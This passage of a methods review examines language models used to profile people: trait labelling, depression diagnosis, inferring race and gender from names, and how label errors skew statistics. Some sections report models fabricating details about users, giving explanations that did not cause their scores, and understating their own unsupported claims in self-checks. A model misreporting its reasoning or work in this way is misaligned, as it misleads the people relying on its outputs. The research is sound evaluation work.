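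These codebooks all label events or policies, not people. The same problem could well arise in profiling, because trait names such as "extraversion" also have strong everyday meanings, but these studies did not test this. Larger models may follow definitions better.

### Removing the evidence

A model can follow a definition and still apply it to the wrong evidence. An evaluator can investigate this by deleting part of the text and checking whether the model's label still matches the reference label.

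*LEX-EC* (Harbison and Goel, 2026) had models label people "high" or "low" on each Big Five trait from their writing. The people had all filled in a personality questionnaire, and their writing was of three kinds: 2,468 essays of whatever came to mind (672 words on average), 226 introductions that students had posted on a course forum (89 words) and 164 single Facebook statuses (17 words). Harbison and Goel then masked the words that revealed topics or demographic details, but kept grammatical words, emotion words, words about thinking, punctuation and emoji. "I was worried because the pallets were still in the freezer" would become something like "I was worried because the _ were still in the _".

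The table shows agreement with the questionnaire labels for all five traits in the essays and for the traits with the clearest results in the shorter texts.

| Texts and model | Trait | Correlation, full text | Correlation, masked | Kappa, full text | Kappa, masked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Essays, GPT-5.4 mini | Openness | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| | Conscientiousness | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.12 |
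| | Extraversion | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| | Agreeableness | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| | Neuroticism | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Introductions, GPT-4o mini | Extraversion | 0.23 | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.06 |
| Facebook, GPT-4o | Conscientiousness | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.04 |
| | Neuroticism | 0.18 | −0.06 | 0.18 | −0.06 |

Even the best results are weak. A kappa of 0.22 means that 61% of the labels are right, if half the people are "high" and the model labels half of them "high". The Facebook results may be mostly due to chance. Four of the 50 correlations, which covered five models, two prompts and five traits, were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce two or three.

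Masking the topical words in the essays removed nearly half of the agreement for conscientiousness but none for agreeableness. For the introductions, the extraversion result was significant in seven of ten combinations of model and prompt with the full text, but in only two with the masked text.

A drop like this proves that the model used the masked words, but it may have been right to use them. Writing about going to parties every weekend is relevant evidence of extraversion, and masking removes "parties" along with the person's home town and degree course. A stable result doesn't prove that the model applied the theory either, because the model could also use pronouns and emotion words as shortcuts. The masked texts are also shorter and stranger than what people normally write. The Facebook statuses kept about ten words each, only two of them from the lists of emotion and thinking words.

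In *PsyTEx*, Bhandarkar, Wilson and colleagues (2025) asked each of five models how a trait shows in writing and had it mark the passages that fit its own answer. They then removed those passages and asked the model for the label again. If the model had relied on those passages as evidence of the trait, it should now answer "low" much more often.

On the same collection of essays, removing the marked passages greatly changed GPT-4o's labels for conscientiousness, although each model's accuracy averaged over the five traits was between 51% and 57% both with and without them. With the full text, GPT-4o recognised 71% of the people who were high in conscientiousness and 49% of those who were low. Without the passages, it recognised 15% of the high scorers and 93% of the low ones. Its accuracy for conscientiousness fell only from 60% to 54%, so the passages were poor evidence of the trait. Llama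 3 moved in the opposite direction and called more people "high" without the passages.

Some of the movement was noise, since Bhandarkar and colleagues found in separate checks that the models changed 20% to 40% of their decisions when details such as the prompt's wording changed. In one example they give, ChatGPT misread a passage and rated its writer high in narcissism because of a sentence that a human reader might take as gratitude. The writer's actual score was low.

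### Checking a diagnosis against its rule

The Big Five has no rule that says which sentences make a person conscientious. Psychiatric diagnosis does have explicit rules, which makes it easier to check whether a model followed them. The DSM-5, the manual that American psychiatrists use, requires at least five of nine symptoms within the same two weeks for a diagnosis of major depression, among other conditions. One of the five must be depressed mood or loss of interest. If $s_i$ is 1 when symptom $i$ is present and 0 when it is absent, and the first two are those core symptoms, the main part of the rule is

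$$\sum_{i=1}^{9} s_i \ge 5 \quad \text{and} \quad s_1 + s_2 \ge 1$$

Yuan, Tamo and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Evidence-Guided LLMs to Enhance Trustworthy Depression Diagnosis*, turned such criteria into a check on a model's written reasoning. Their logic score is 0 if the reasoning contradicts the manual, 1 if it is partly correct but reaches the wrong conclusion, 2 if it is partly correct and reaches the right one, and 3 if everything is correct. A separate knowledge score, from 0 to 1, compares each statement with facts taken from the manual, such as which symptoms belong to which disorder. The overall score combines the two:

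$$\text{overall} = \lambda \times \text{knowledge} + (1 - \lambda) \times \frac{\text{logic}}{3}$$

In one case, a model diagnosed major depression after finding four symptoms, none of them core. It scored 0 for logic, 0.582 for knowledge and 0.291 overall.

That overall score implies equal weights ($\lambda = 0.5$), but elsewhere the researchers recommend $\lambda = 0.75$, which would give this invalid diagnosis 0.44. With that weight, a diagnosis that breaks the rule outright can still score up to 0.75. The knowledge score is also easier to earn than it looks, because its formula gives 0.5 to reasoning with no support in the manual. A clinic would do better to treat the logic score as a requirement than to average it with another score.

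Yuan and colleagues also tested a prompt that leads the model through the symptoms, the criteria and the exclusions in order. On 1,339 conversations between patients and clinicians, Gemini's accuracy rose from 79% with a direct request to 88% with this prompt, and that of OpenBioLLM, a medical model, rose from 31% to 76%. The reference labels came from GPT-4o mini, which had applied the manual's criteria to symptoms that experts had marked, so "accuracy" here means agreement with another language model's diagnosis. The logic score also relies on a language model to apply the rules, so it could contain the kind of mistake it is meant to detect.

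The model could report only whether each symptom is present, with a quotation from the patient, and an ordinary program could count the symptoms and apply the five-symptom rule. Pita proposes this design for theoretical constructs in general, with the construct split into parts, a quotation required for each part and the results combined by a stated rule. If a label is wrong, a reviewer can then find out which part failed. The ADAPTS system partly followed this design by scoring each symptom of depression in a separate call.

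A stated rule ensures that the symptoms are counted correctly, but not that the patient reported them. Neither of Yuan and colleagues' scores compares the reasoning with what the patient said. If a model invented a complaint of insomnia, it would pass the knowledge score, because insomnia is a symptom of depression, and the logic score would include it in the symptom count.

### Tracing claims back to the source

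To catch invented evidence, an evaluator has to compare each claim about a person with what the person wrote or said. In *The Personalization Mirage*, Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026) did this for 143,616 claims. They created 150 fictional users and gave 12 models three facts about each, for example that the user was a software engineer in Seattle, had been rock climbing and had a cat that knocked over the coffee. The models then carried out six tasks for each user, such as choosing a birthday present or writing a letter of recommendation. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, sorted the models' claims about the users into four categories. The claims about Dana in the table are invented, and the shares are averages across the 12 models.

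| Category | Basis of the claim | Example for Dana | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grounded | The person stated it | She had every shelf counted twice | 25.9% |
| Reasonable | One common-sense step from what the person stated | She checks for mistakes | 32.5% |
| Stereotyped | The person's job or group | She prefers practical work to paperwork | 10.5% |
| Fabricated | Nothing | She has managed a budget | 31.1% |

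On average, 41.6% of the claims were stereotyped or fabricated. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had 35.1% and the worst, Qwen3-8B, had 48.7%. A person who couldn't see the judge's labels sorted 400 of the claims and agreed with the judge on 89.8% of them (kappa 0.863). On the simpler question of whether a claim was acceptable, they agreed on 95.0% (kappa 0.900). This agreement is good, but it comes from one annotator and one judge.

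The share of claims that were stereotyped or fabricated depended heavily on the task. It was 57.8% when the models described the user's home, which none of the facts mentioned. One model, for example, inferred a modern, functional flat from the job of software engineer. The share was 27.0% for the birthday present, where a model could choose something for a climber. In letters of recommendation, the task closest to hiring, it was 48.2%. These were mostly fabrications, because such letters conventionally praise specific achievements and the models had none to report.

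These tasks encouraged the models to invent details, because they required specific, personal answers but supplied only three facts. When Sun and colleagues instead asked the models to list what they could infer and explain each inference, the judge found fault with only 0.7% to 4.6% of the claims. An employer who asks for a vivid portrait of Dana will probably get more invented details than one who asks for a list of findings with the evidence for each.

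For fictional users who fit a stereotype, such as a female nurse who enjoys yoga, 44.8% of the claims lacked support, compared with 37.0% for users who defied one, such as a male kindergarten teacher who lifts weights. All 12 models had a gap in this direction. This may be because the facts about the second group were harder to embellish with stereotypes.

An unsupported claim can persist if the system stores it. In a pilot with two fictional users, GPT-5.5's notes on each grew from about 19 inferred attributes to 125 over eight rounds of conversation. The model kept the note "urban professional lifestyle" after one user described visiting a big city for fun for the first time. Under the prompt, the models had to keep old entries unless new information contradicted them, so some growth was inevitable, but this entry could reasonably have been removed.

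Source checking measures whether the source supports a claim, not whether the claim is true. If a model says Dana managed a budget and nothing in her application mentions it, the claim is a fabrication even if she did manage one. A claim can also be fully supported but irrelevant to the trait. Dana's application says she works in a warehouse, but that is no evidence that she is conscientious.

### Knowing how traits go together

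The best evidence that language models have absorbed psychological theory comes from a different kind of task, used in *From Five Dimensions to Many* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025; later published at ICLR 2026). (This Liu is not the one who compared twenty prompts.) The researchers gave models one person's answers to 20 Big Five items at a time and asked them to fill in nine other questionnaires as that person, on subjects such as stress, anxiety, resilience and self-compassion. The data came from 816 people in China who had answered all the questionnaires themselves.

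They then calculated how the scales correlated with one another in the simulated answers and in the real ones. The two patterns matched closely, with an $R^2$ above 0.88 (1 would mean that one pattern predicts the other perfectly). For Gemini 2.5 Flash it was 0.92. A simpler program that only compared the meanings of the questions reached 0.52, so the models did more than match similar words. The models performed nearly as well as conventional methods trained on the data, even though they were given no examples from it.

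The models also exaggerated the correlations. Gemini's were about 1.42 times as strong as the real ones, so a correlation of 0.30 among people became roughly 0.43. Liu and colleagues attribute this to noise, which weakens correlations in the human answers but is missing from the models' answers. They found that adding noise to one model's answers reduced the exaggeration. But noise is probably only part of the cause. The reliability of the simulated answers averaged 0.87, compared with 0.75 for the human ones, and by Spearman's formula that difference alone would make correlations between the nine questionnaires only about 1.16 times as strong. Another likely cause is that the models derived their answers to every questionnaire from the same 20 answers. If a model predicts both stress and anxiety mostly from neuroticism, the two predictions will be more strongly correlated than stress and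 anxiety are in real people.

A model can reproduce the correlations between scales in a population without describing any individual correctly. Suppose a model produced a set of answers for each of the 816 people, and someone then assigned every set to the wrong person. The correlations would stay the same because each set would still be intact, but the answers would be worthless as descriptions of individuals. The close match in correlations therefore doesn't show how accurate the models were for each person, which the researchers measured separately.

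The models in this study also started from questionnaire answers. Dana's employer has only her text, so the model has to estimate her traits before it can apply anything it knows about how traits go together. Suppose neuroticism correlates at 0.50 with stress. A model that estimates neuroticism from interviews as poorly as GPT-4.1 mini did, with a correlation of 0.07, could then expect its predictions of stress to correlate with the real scores at

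$$0.07 \times 0.50 = 0.035$$

if the interviews reveal stress only through neuroticism. Perfect knowledge of the theory can't make up for the poor first step. It can even make a wrong profile more convincing, because a model that misjudges Dana as anxious will add that she copes badly with pressure and dislikes uncertainty, and the parts will fit together well.

### Why a convincing explanation may not be the cause

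Dana's prompt asks for the number first. The model writes "72" and then a sentence about stocktaking, which therefore cannot have influenced the score. The sentence follows from the 72 and fits it, and the model could probably have written an equally fluent one for 55.

Asking for the reasoning first lets it affect the number, but the reasoning may still leave out some of what determined it. In the hiring tests, models gave reasons that did not match their decisions, and in the speech-based screening, models with similar scores cited mostly different words. Liu and colleagues had several other models read the reasoning from the questionnaire study and judge which of the 20 answers it relied on. These judgements matched the weights of a statistical model fitted to the human data almost perfectly for whole traits (a correlation of 0.98), but only weakly for single answers (0.21).

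They also gave the models only the short personality summaries from this reasoning, without the original 20 answers. The simulated questionnaires had much the same pattern as before. This shows that a summary contains enough information to produce such answers, but not that the models relied on it when they also had the 20 answers.

Explanations can also change without any improvement in the labels. Harbison and Goel asked GPT-4o mini to explain its extraversion labels for the 226 student introductions. With a plain request, 50.0% of the explanations were about language or style. When they told the model to prefer linguistic evidence to topics and demographics, the share rose to 67.7%. Across the models they tested, neither prompt gave consistently better predictions of the questionnaire labels, so a recruiter who preferred the more linguistic explanations would have had no reason to expect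 better labels. With the plain request, the explanations mentioned sport or fitness for 14 students whom the model correctly labelled "high" and for 14 whom it wrongly labelled "high". One person coded all the explanations, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

Having the model check its own claims has a similar weakness. In Sun and colleagues' study, Qwen3-8B classed 13.0% of its own claims as stereotyped or fabricated, the lowest figure of the 12 models, while the independent judge classed 48.7% that way, the highest. Across the 12 models, those that flagged fewer of their own claims as unsupported tended to make more unsupported claims, although with so few models this could be chance. The self-checks were more useful for comparing responses from the same model, and for most models they were fairly good at identifying which responses contained the most unsupported claims.

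An evaluator can test a model's explanation by changing the part of the text it cites. Suppose the model explains Dana's score of 72 by citing a sentence that says she had every shelf counted twice. The evaluator deletes that sentence and scores the text again several times, to allow for random variation. If the average stays at 72, the sentence was not necessary for the score, though it may have been one of several sufficient reasons. If the average falls to 62, the sentence mattered, but perhaps only because deleting it made the text shorter. The evaluator then restores the sentence and instead deletes one of the same length about the weather. If the average falls to 62 again, the double counting was probably not the reason for the first drop.

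## From labels to group statistics and individual decisions

Many people use profiling systems to learn about groups and never look at any one person's label. A researcher might have a model infer the sex of 20,000 authors to find out whether women's articles get fewer citations, and an employer might compare the average scores of older and younger applicants. Mistakes about individuals usually don't cancel out in averages like these.

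### How wrong labels shrink a gap

Suppose 70% of the women and 20% of the men at a large company have taken a training course, so the true gap is 50 percentage points. The company's records contain names but not sex, so an analyst uses a model to label everyone "female" or "male". Of the people labelled female, 85% are women, and of those labelled male, 80% are men.

Both labelled groups are now mixtures. Attendance in the "female" group is 0.85 × 70% + 0.15 × 20% = 62.5%, and in the "male" group it is 0.80 × 20% + 0.20 × 70% = 30%. The analyst sees a gap of 32.5 points instead of 50. In general,

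$$\text{observed gap} = \text{true gap} \times (\text{PPV} + \text{NPV} - 1)$$

where PPV (positive predictive value) is the share of positive labels that are correct, here 0.85, and NPV (negative predictive value) is the share of negative labels that are correct, here 0.80.

The formula holds only if the outcome is unrelated to the label once the true group is known. In the example, this means that women whom the model mistook for men must have attended the course as often as other women. If older women have more recognisable names and also attended more often, the observed gap could be larger or smaller than the formula predicts. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), like several other works, distinguishes random errors, which pull an estimate towards zero, from errors related to the data, which can push it in any direction and even reverse its sign.

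A reversed group difference is easy to construct when group membership is known and a model supplies the scores. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) works through a case in which a model scores one group slightly too high and the other too low by the same amount. Suppose a model scores women's conscientiousness two points too high and men's two points too low. With equal numbers of each, the average error is zero, but the gap between the groups shifts by four points. If the men's true average is three points higher, the women's will appear to be one point higher.

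Even highly accurate labels can produce misleading statistics. In *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023) simulated a study with labels that were 90% accurate. They calculated 95% confidence intervals, which should contain the true value in 95% of samples. The intervals contained it only 40% of the time because the calculation did not account for errors in the labels.

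### Accuracy on the names a model chooses to label

This kind of research often uses names, and studies of names also show what happens when a model declines to answer. *Who Gets Counted?* (Pipal, Wack and Vogel, 2026) compared three language models with seven traditional tools for inferring gender or race from names. The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and the small open model Qwen 2.5 7B, none of them recent by late 2026.

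Besides each tool's coverage (the share of people it labels), they report two kinds of accuracy. Conditional accuracy is the share of the tool's labels that are correct, and total accuracy is the share of all the people who get a correct label:

$$\text{total accuracy} = \text{coverage} \times \text{conditional accuracy}$$

A tool can raise its conditional accuracy by skipping hard cases. Suppose half of the names in a list are easy and any tool gets 95% of them right, while the other half are hard and any tool gets 60% right. A tool that labels every name is correct 77.5% of the time. A tool that labels only the easy names has a conditional accuracy of 95% but a total accuracy of 47.5%.

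The first study used 10,000 Chinese given names in Latin letters, which often don't reveal gender because they leave out the characters and tones. Pipal and colleagues knew what share of each name's bearers were women, and deliberately included many ambiguous names. Genderize.io, which looks up how often men and women have a name, labelled 79% of the names and chose the more common gender for 70% of those. Gemini labelled only 28% but chose the more common gender for 88% of those. For Haiku, the figures were 8% and 85%.

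Haiku and Genderize.io were each right on 85.4% of the 735 names that both labelled, so Haiku's advantage came entirely from which names it labelled. Gemini was still more accurate than Genderize.io on the names they had both labelled, 87.7% to 80.9%. In a trial on 200 names, asking Haiku which gender a name is more often associated with made it label all of them, but its accuracy fell from 94% to 55%.

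The second study used 19,998 voters in North Carolina, where the public voter file records the race that people report. The table covers the 17,998 who reported being White, Black, Hispanic or Asian.

| Tool | Coverage | Conditional accuracy | Total accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| pyethnicity | 100% | 78.5% | 78.5% |
| WRU with neighbourhood | 99.6% | 74.1% | 73.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90.7% | 78.6% | 71.2% |
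| Qwen 2.5 7B | 95.6% | 73.5% | 70.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 50.5% | 89.3% | 45.1% |

WRU combines census figures on surnames with the racial make-up of the area where someone lives. Pyethnicity is a neural network trained on US voter files, which probably helped it here. It was correct slightly more often than Haiku on the voters that both labelled (90.0% to 89.3%). When Pipal and colleagues restricted pyethnicity to the half of the voters it was most confident about, it was correct on 94.1% of them.

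Haiku refused to classify 21% of the voters and answered "Unknown" for another 29%. It labelled 82% of Hispanic voters but only 25% of Black voters. Of the labels it gave Black voters, 67% were correct, so it correctly labelled 17% of all Black voters. Haiku's coverage fell from 54% to 31% when the prompt included a voter's county, although this should have made the task easier, perhaps because the request then looked more like a question about an identifiable person. The prompt also described everyone, including the voters, as an academic author, which may have affected the answers.

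For the third study, a research assistant looked up 300 authors cited in political science journals and recorded their apparent race and gender. A second person coded 75 of them and mostly agreed (kappa 0.81 for race and 0.94 for gender). Haiku matched the assistant's race label for 89.5% of the authors it labelled, compared with 80.3% for surname-only WRU and 71.0% for pyethnicity. The sample overrepresented hard cases, so Pipal and colleagues also weighted it to resemble all cited authors. WRU then matched 94.6% and Haiku 94.3%, with each labelling about two thirds of the authors. For gender, every tool matched the assistant's label for at least 97% of the authors it labelled.

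### From the voters' labels to gaps between groups

Pipal and colleagues could also check the group statistics each tool would produce, because the voter file contains party registration and age. In the sample, 73.3% of Black voters and 20.4% of White voters were registered Democrats, a gap of 52.9 percentage points. White voters were 4.3 years older on average.

The usual method, called using hard labels, treats each label as the person's true race. Another method uses a tool's probabilities as weights. If a tool gives a voter a 60% chance of being Black and a 40% chance of being White, that voter counts as 0.6 of a person in the Black average and 0.4 in the White average. Weighting usually shrinks the gap between the groups more than hard labels do, because the voter's party registration counts towards both averages.

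A third method, BIRDiE, uses the outcome itself to work out the groups' rates. As a simplified example, suppose two sets of surnames are equally common. In set A, 80% of people are Black and 20% White, and 62% are Democrats. In set B, 20% are Black and 80% White, and 32% are Democrats.

- Hard labels treat everyone in set A as Black and everyone in set B as White, which gives a gap of 62 − 32 = 30 points.
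- Weighting gives 0.8 × 62 + 0.2 × 32 = 56% for Black voters and 0.2 × 62 + 0.8 × 32 = 38% for White voters, a gap of 18 points.
- The third approach looks for the two rates, $b$ for Black voters and $w$ for White voters, that would produce the observed figures:

$$0.8b + 0.2w = 0.62, \qquad 0.2b + 0.8w = 0.32$$

The solution is $b$ = 0.72 and $w$ = 0.22, a gap of 50 percentage points. It is correct if Black voters are Democrats at the same rate in sets A and B, and likewise for White voters. BIRDiE fits a statistical model to many names at once, using the similar assumption that a name gives no further information about the outcome once race and place are known.

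The results for the real voters followed the same order.

| Method | Gap in Democratic registration | Gap in average age |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Voters' own answers | 52.9 points | 4.3 years |
| Haiku's labels | 33.8 | 10.3 |
| Gemini's labels | 25.8 | 5.7 |
| Pyethnicity's labels | 27.2 | 3.8 |
| Haiku's labels, with pyethnicity's where missing | 26.7 | 4.2 |
| Weighting by pyethnicity's probabilities | 20.6 | 3.3 |
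| BIRDiE with WRU's surname and county probabilities | 54.1 | 4.9 |

Across the tools, hard labels understated the registration gap by 36% to 65%, and weighting understated it by 58% to 81%. Haiku had the best hard labels for party registration and the worst for age. Its age gap was more than twice the true one, which the shrinking-gap formula can't explain because the kind of misclassification it describes only makes gaps smaller.

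Most of the excess came from leaving out voters for whom Haiku answered "Unknown". The Black voters in this group were 55.0 years old on average, compared with 50.1 for all Black voters, so leaving them out lowered the average age of those who remained. Replacing every label Haiku gave with the voter's own answer would still leave an age gap of 8.7 years among the labelled voters. Distinctively Black first names are more common among younger people, which could explain the pattern, though the study did not test this.

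Filling in the missing labels with those from pyethnicity brought the estimated age gap almost exactly to the true figure, but made the estimated registration gap less accurate because it added pyethnicity's mistakes. Haiku's labels implied that 9.7% of the sample was Black, when the true figure was 25%.

One version of BIRDiE, which used probabilities from surnames alone and a separate estimate for each county, understated the registration gap by 12 points. The results come from one state and two outcomes. BIRDiE also needs trustworthy probabilities, which a model that outputs only a label such as "White" or "Black" does not supply.

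Pipal and colleagues combined the language models' answers with WRU's probabilities. This raised the share of correct individual labels from 74.1% to as much as 79.4%, higher than any single tool achieved, but did not improve BIRDiE's estimates of the gaps. The language models used the same surnames as WRU, so the combined probabilities counted that evidence twice and were overconfident.

### LLM hacking

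The voter study tested one question with a few tools. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) tested many questions to see how often a researcher would reach a wrong conclusion. They call it "LLM hacking" whenever the choice of model, prompt or settings leads to a wrong conclusion, even if the researcher did not intend it.

They collected 37 labelling tasks from 21 datasets, such as judging whether a text is humorous, polite or hateful. From these they made 2,361 hypotheses about differences between two groups of texts, for example that Conservative manifestos in the UK take right-wing economic positions more often than Labour ones. Eighteen models labelled the texts, using at least five prompts per task, and they compared the result of each statistical test on the models' labels with the result of the same test on human labels.

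A test could go wrong by finding a significant difference where the human labels showed none (a false positive), by missing a difference, or by finding it in the wrong direction. The overall risk combines the three rates:

$$\text{risk} = \frac{\text{false positives} + \text{misses} + \text{reversals}}{2}$$

The first rate applies to hypotheses where the human labels show no difference, and the other two apply to hypotheses where they show one, so the formula gives both kinds equal weight. GPT-4o's rates were 26.3%, 31.7% and 4.3%, for a risk of about 31%. The other strongest models had similar risks, and the smallest had a risk of about 50%, compared with 53% for random labels.

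The risk also varied by task, from 5% for humour to over 65% for some models on political ideology. More accurate labels lowered the risk on average, but in one task some labels with an F1 of 0.93 still led to wrong conclusions half the time. Even when GPT-4o's labels correctly showed a difference, the estimate of its size was off by 40% on average.

Part of the 31% comes from the strict rule for what counts as a mistake. If the human labels give a p-value of 0.051 and the model's labels give 0.049, the two p-values fall on opposite sides of the usual 0.05 threshold and the result counts as a false positive. False positives became much more common near the threshold, approaching 70%, but errors remained frequent far from it.

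### Why prompts seem to matter both very little and a great deal

Baumann and colleagues analyzed what predicts the risk and found that features of the prompt accounted for about 0.1% of the explained variance. Yet for 94.4% of the hypotheses with no real difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a statistically significant difference.

The first figure measures less than it appears to, because the analysis explained only 15.4% of the variation in risk and the prompt's share is a tiny part of that. The analysis also included only two features of the prompt, whether it contained examples and how detailed it was, so it would not capture the effect of rewording a sentence.

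The two findings also measure different things. Suppose two prompts each give a false positive for 26 out of 100 hypotheses. Their risk is the same, so the choice of prompt explains none of the variation in risk. But if the false positives occur for different hypotheses, a researcher who tries both prompts and reports the more exciting result could get a false positive for up to 52 of the 100.

With 18 models and at least five prompts, there were at least 90 combinations to choose from. If each independently had a 5% chance of a false positive, at least one would produce a false positive 99% of the time. Real combinations share many of their errors, which makes that less likely, but their individual false-positive rates were also several times higher than 5%. When Baumann and colleagues kept only the seven best models, the share of cases with at least one false positive fell from 94.4% to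 69.7%.

Dishonest researchers could use the same freedom to hide a real difference in 98.1% of cases and to reverse it in 68.3%. An employer who wanted a clean bias audit could similarly try prompts until the gap between men and women disappeared. Fixing the configuration before seeing any results prevents this. A stricter safeguard is to register the plan and then run it on the first suitable model released afterwards, so that nobody can tune the prompt on that model in advance.

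### Newer models

The models in this test, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, are old by late 2026. Larger models had a lower risk, but the gains were shrinking. Going from 8 billion to 70 billion parameters reduced Llama's risk only from 37% to 32%.

Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2026), in *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research*, used newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemma 4, on three political datasets and found that the choice of labels could still reverse the sign of a result. They did not rerun the 2,361 hypotheses, so it is unknown whether the 31% has fallen.

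In one dataset, language models had to identify uncivil tweets by politicians so that researchers could compare the parties. The most accurate model missed 47% of the uncivil tweets and wrongly flagged 16% of the civil ones. For 46% of all the tweets, at least one of the six models tested gave the wrong label. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) also reports persistent disagreement among leading models, and concludes that choosing a model means choosing a particular pattern of errors.

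Timoneda and Vallejo Vera also measured how much the models' mistakes overlapped. For each pair of models, they divided the number of texts both got wrong by the number at least one got wrong. For the tweets, the average overlap between language models was 0.52, compared with about 0.13 if their errors had been unrelated. Five language models all got the same 298 tweets wrong, so a majority vote among them would have been wrong too. RoBERTa, an older kind of model that the researchers had trained on human labels, got 182 of those tweets right.

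### Using a human-labelled sample to correct the estimate

If people label a random sample of the texts, a researcher can estimate the model's errors and subtract them. Egami and colleagues call their method design-based supervised learning. It replaces each label with

$$\tilde{y}_i = \hat{y}_i + \frac{R_i}{\pi_i}\,(y_i - \hat{y}_i)$$

Here $\hat{y}_i$ is the prediction for person $i$, $y_i$ is the human label, $R_i$ is 1 if a human labelled that person and 0 otherwise, and $\pi_i$ is that person's chance of being in the human-labelled sample. In the simplest version, the prediction is the language model's label, but Egami and colleagues train a second model to improve the prediction.

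Suppose a model labels 60% of 500 women and 45% of 500 men "high" in conscientiousness, a gap of 15 percentage points. Trained raters then read the answers of 50 of the women and 50 of the men, chosen at random.

| | Women | Men |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "High" according to the model | 60% | 45% |
| Wrongly "high" among the 50 checked | 8 | 2 |
| Wrongly "low" among the 50 checked | 3 | 4 |
| Correction | −5/50 = −10 points | +2/50 = +4 points |
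| Corrected estimate | 50% | 49% |

The gap almost disappears. Each checked person had a one-in-ten chance of selection, so each error in the sample stands for ten in the whole group. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues published in 2023, corrects an average in essentially the same way, by adding the average error in the human-labelled sample to the average prediction for everyone.

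The correction works even if the model is badly biased, but the researcher has to know each person's chance of being selected for human labelling, which rules out picking whichever cases look odd. The human labels also have to be right. If the raters favour fluent writers, the corrected estimate will have the same bias.

In one test, Egami and colleagues used a model that was 78% accurate to estimate how much of a set of texts was misinformation. Without correction, the 95% confidence intervals contained the true share less than 1% of the time. With 100 human labels and the correction, they contained it 96% of the time.

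Corrected estimates are less precise than you would expect from the number of model labels. In the conscientiousness example, the corrected gap is 1 point with a margin of error of about 16 points, so a real gap of 10 points would probably go undetected. Using only the 100 human labels would give a margin of about 20 points, so adding the 1,000 model labels reduces the margin by only about 4 points.

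Baumann and colleagues found that adding human labels to the model's labels without a correction left the false positive rate at 30% to 38%. Corrections lowered the rate, in the best case to the intended 5%, but raised the rate of missed differences by up to 60 percentage points. On average, using 1,000 human labels and no model labels worked best, though it still led to wrong conclusions about 20% of the time.

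This seems to contradict Egami and colleagues, who found corrected estimates more precise than those from human labels alone. The quality of the model's labels may explain the difference. In Egami and colleagues' tests with 100 human labels, the typical error fell from 5.0 to 4.3 points when the model was 78% accurate, but only to 4.9 when it was 57% accurate, which is little better than guessing.

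Timoneda and Vallejo Vera recovered much of the lost precision by combining several open models before applying the correction. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) proposes replacing all the human labels with several imperfect ones, such as labels from different language models. Any such method has to assume something about how the labels' errors are related, and the overlap of 0.52 shows that different models can be wrong about the same texts.

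### What a flag means for one person

An individual decision raises a different problem, which is easiest to see when the condition is rare. Suppose 2% of people have a condition, and a model detects 90% of those who have it (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 90% of those who don't (its specificity). Out of 10,000 people:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Has the condition | 180 | 20 | 200 |
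| Does not have it | 980 | 8,820 | 9,800 |
| Total | 1,160 | 8,840 | 10,000 |

Only 180 of the 1,160 people flagged have the condition, or 15.5%. The other 980 are false alarms. They outnumber the real cases because 10% of a very large group is more than 90% of a small one. In symbols, with prevalence $p$,

$$\text{PPV} = \frac{\text{sensitivity} \times p}{\text{sensitivity} \times p + (1 - \text{specificity})(1 - p)}$$

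The same model's flags would be correct much more often in a study that included a higher proportion of people with the condition. In the depression interviews described earlier, 30% of participants screened positive. At that prevalence, 79% of the people flagged would have the condition. At a prevalence of 2%, the specificity would have to rise from 90% to about 98% for half of the people flagged to have it.

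Race labels have this problem too. Pipal and colleagues sampled equal numbers of Black and White voters, and 81% of the people pyethnicity labelled Black were Black. If its error rates stayed the same in a population with the racial makeup of the United States, the figure would be about 56% by the same arithmetic.

Rare conditions also distort group comparisons. In the example, PPV is 0.155 and NPV is 0.998, so the shrinking-gap formula gives a factor of 0.153. If people with the condition differed from people without it by 50 points on some outcome, flagged and unflagged people would differ by less than 8 points.

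A second test can help if it makes different mistakes. If a second model had the same sensitivity and specificity as the first, and its errors were unrelated to the first model's, 62% of the people flagged by both would have the condition. Running the first model again would add much less, because most of its errors would recur, and another language model might share many of them. A clinician's errors in an interview are more likely to be independent of the model's. Interviewing only the people flagged would take 1,160 interviews instead of 10,000, but it would miss the 20 people with the condition whom the model cleared.

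Statistical corrections don't help with individual decisions. In the conscientiousness example, the correction implies that about 80 of the 500 women have a wrong "high" label and about 30 have a wrong "low" one. The raters found 11 of these women, but the correction doesn't identify the rest, so they keep their wrong labels. The employer could bring the share labelled "high" down to 50% by relabelling 50 women at random from "high" to "low", but most of those changes would turn a correct label into a wrong one.

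The corrected values themselves are not scores for individuals either. If the model labels a woman "high" (1) and the rater disagrees (0), the formula gives her

$$1 + \frac{1}{0.1}(0 - 1) = -9$$

The −9 offsets similar errors among women whose answers nobody checked, and it does not measure her conscientiousness. For this reason, Egami and colleagues list decisions about individual documents among the uses their method does not cover. If Dana were one of the 500 women, the correction could improve the employer's estimate of the gap between women and men, but her own label would change only if she were among the 50 whose answers a rater had read.

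## Harms to the people profiled and what the law requires

Suppose Dana is qualified and applies to five employers whose software wrongly rejects 30% of qualified applicants. If the errors are random, the chance that all five reject her is 0.3⁵, or about 0.2%. If the employers share a system that makes the same decision about her each time, the chance is 30%. Qualified applicants get 1.5 wrongful rejections on average in both cases, but random errors are spread over most applicants, while the shared system rejects the same 30% every time, so they get no interviews with any of the five employers.

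Random errors are still unfair, because they treat equally qualified people differently, as Talenteria's software did with identical CVs. But an applicant who loses out through a random error has a normal chance with the next employer, while a consistent error will make them fail again wherever the same system is used.

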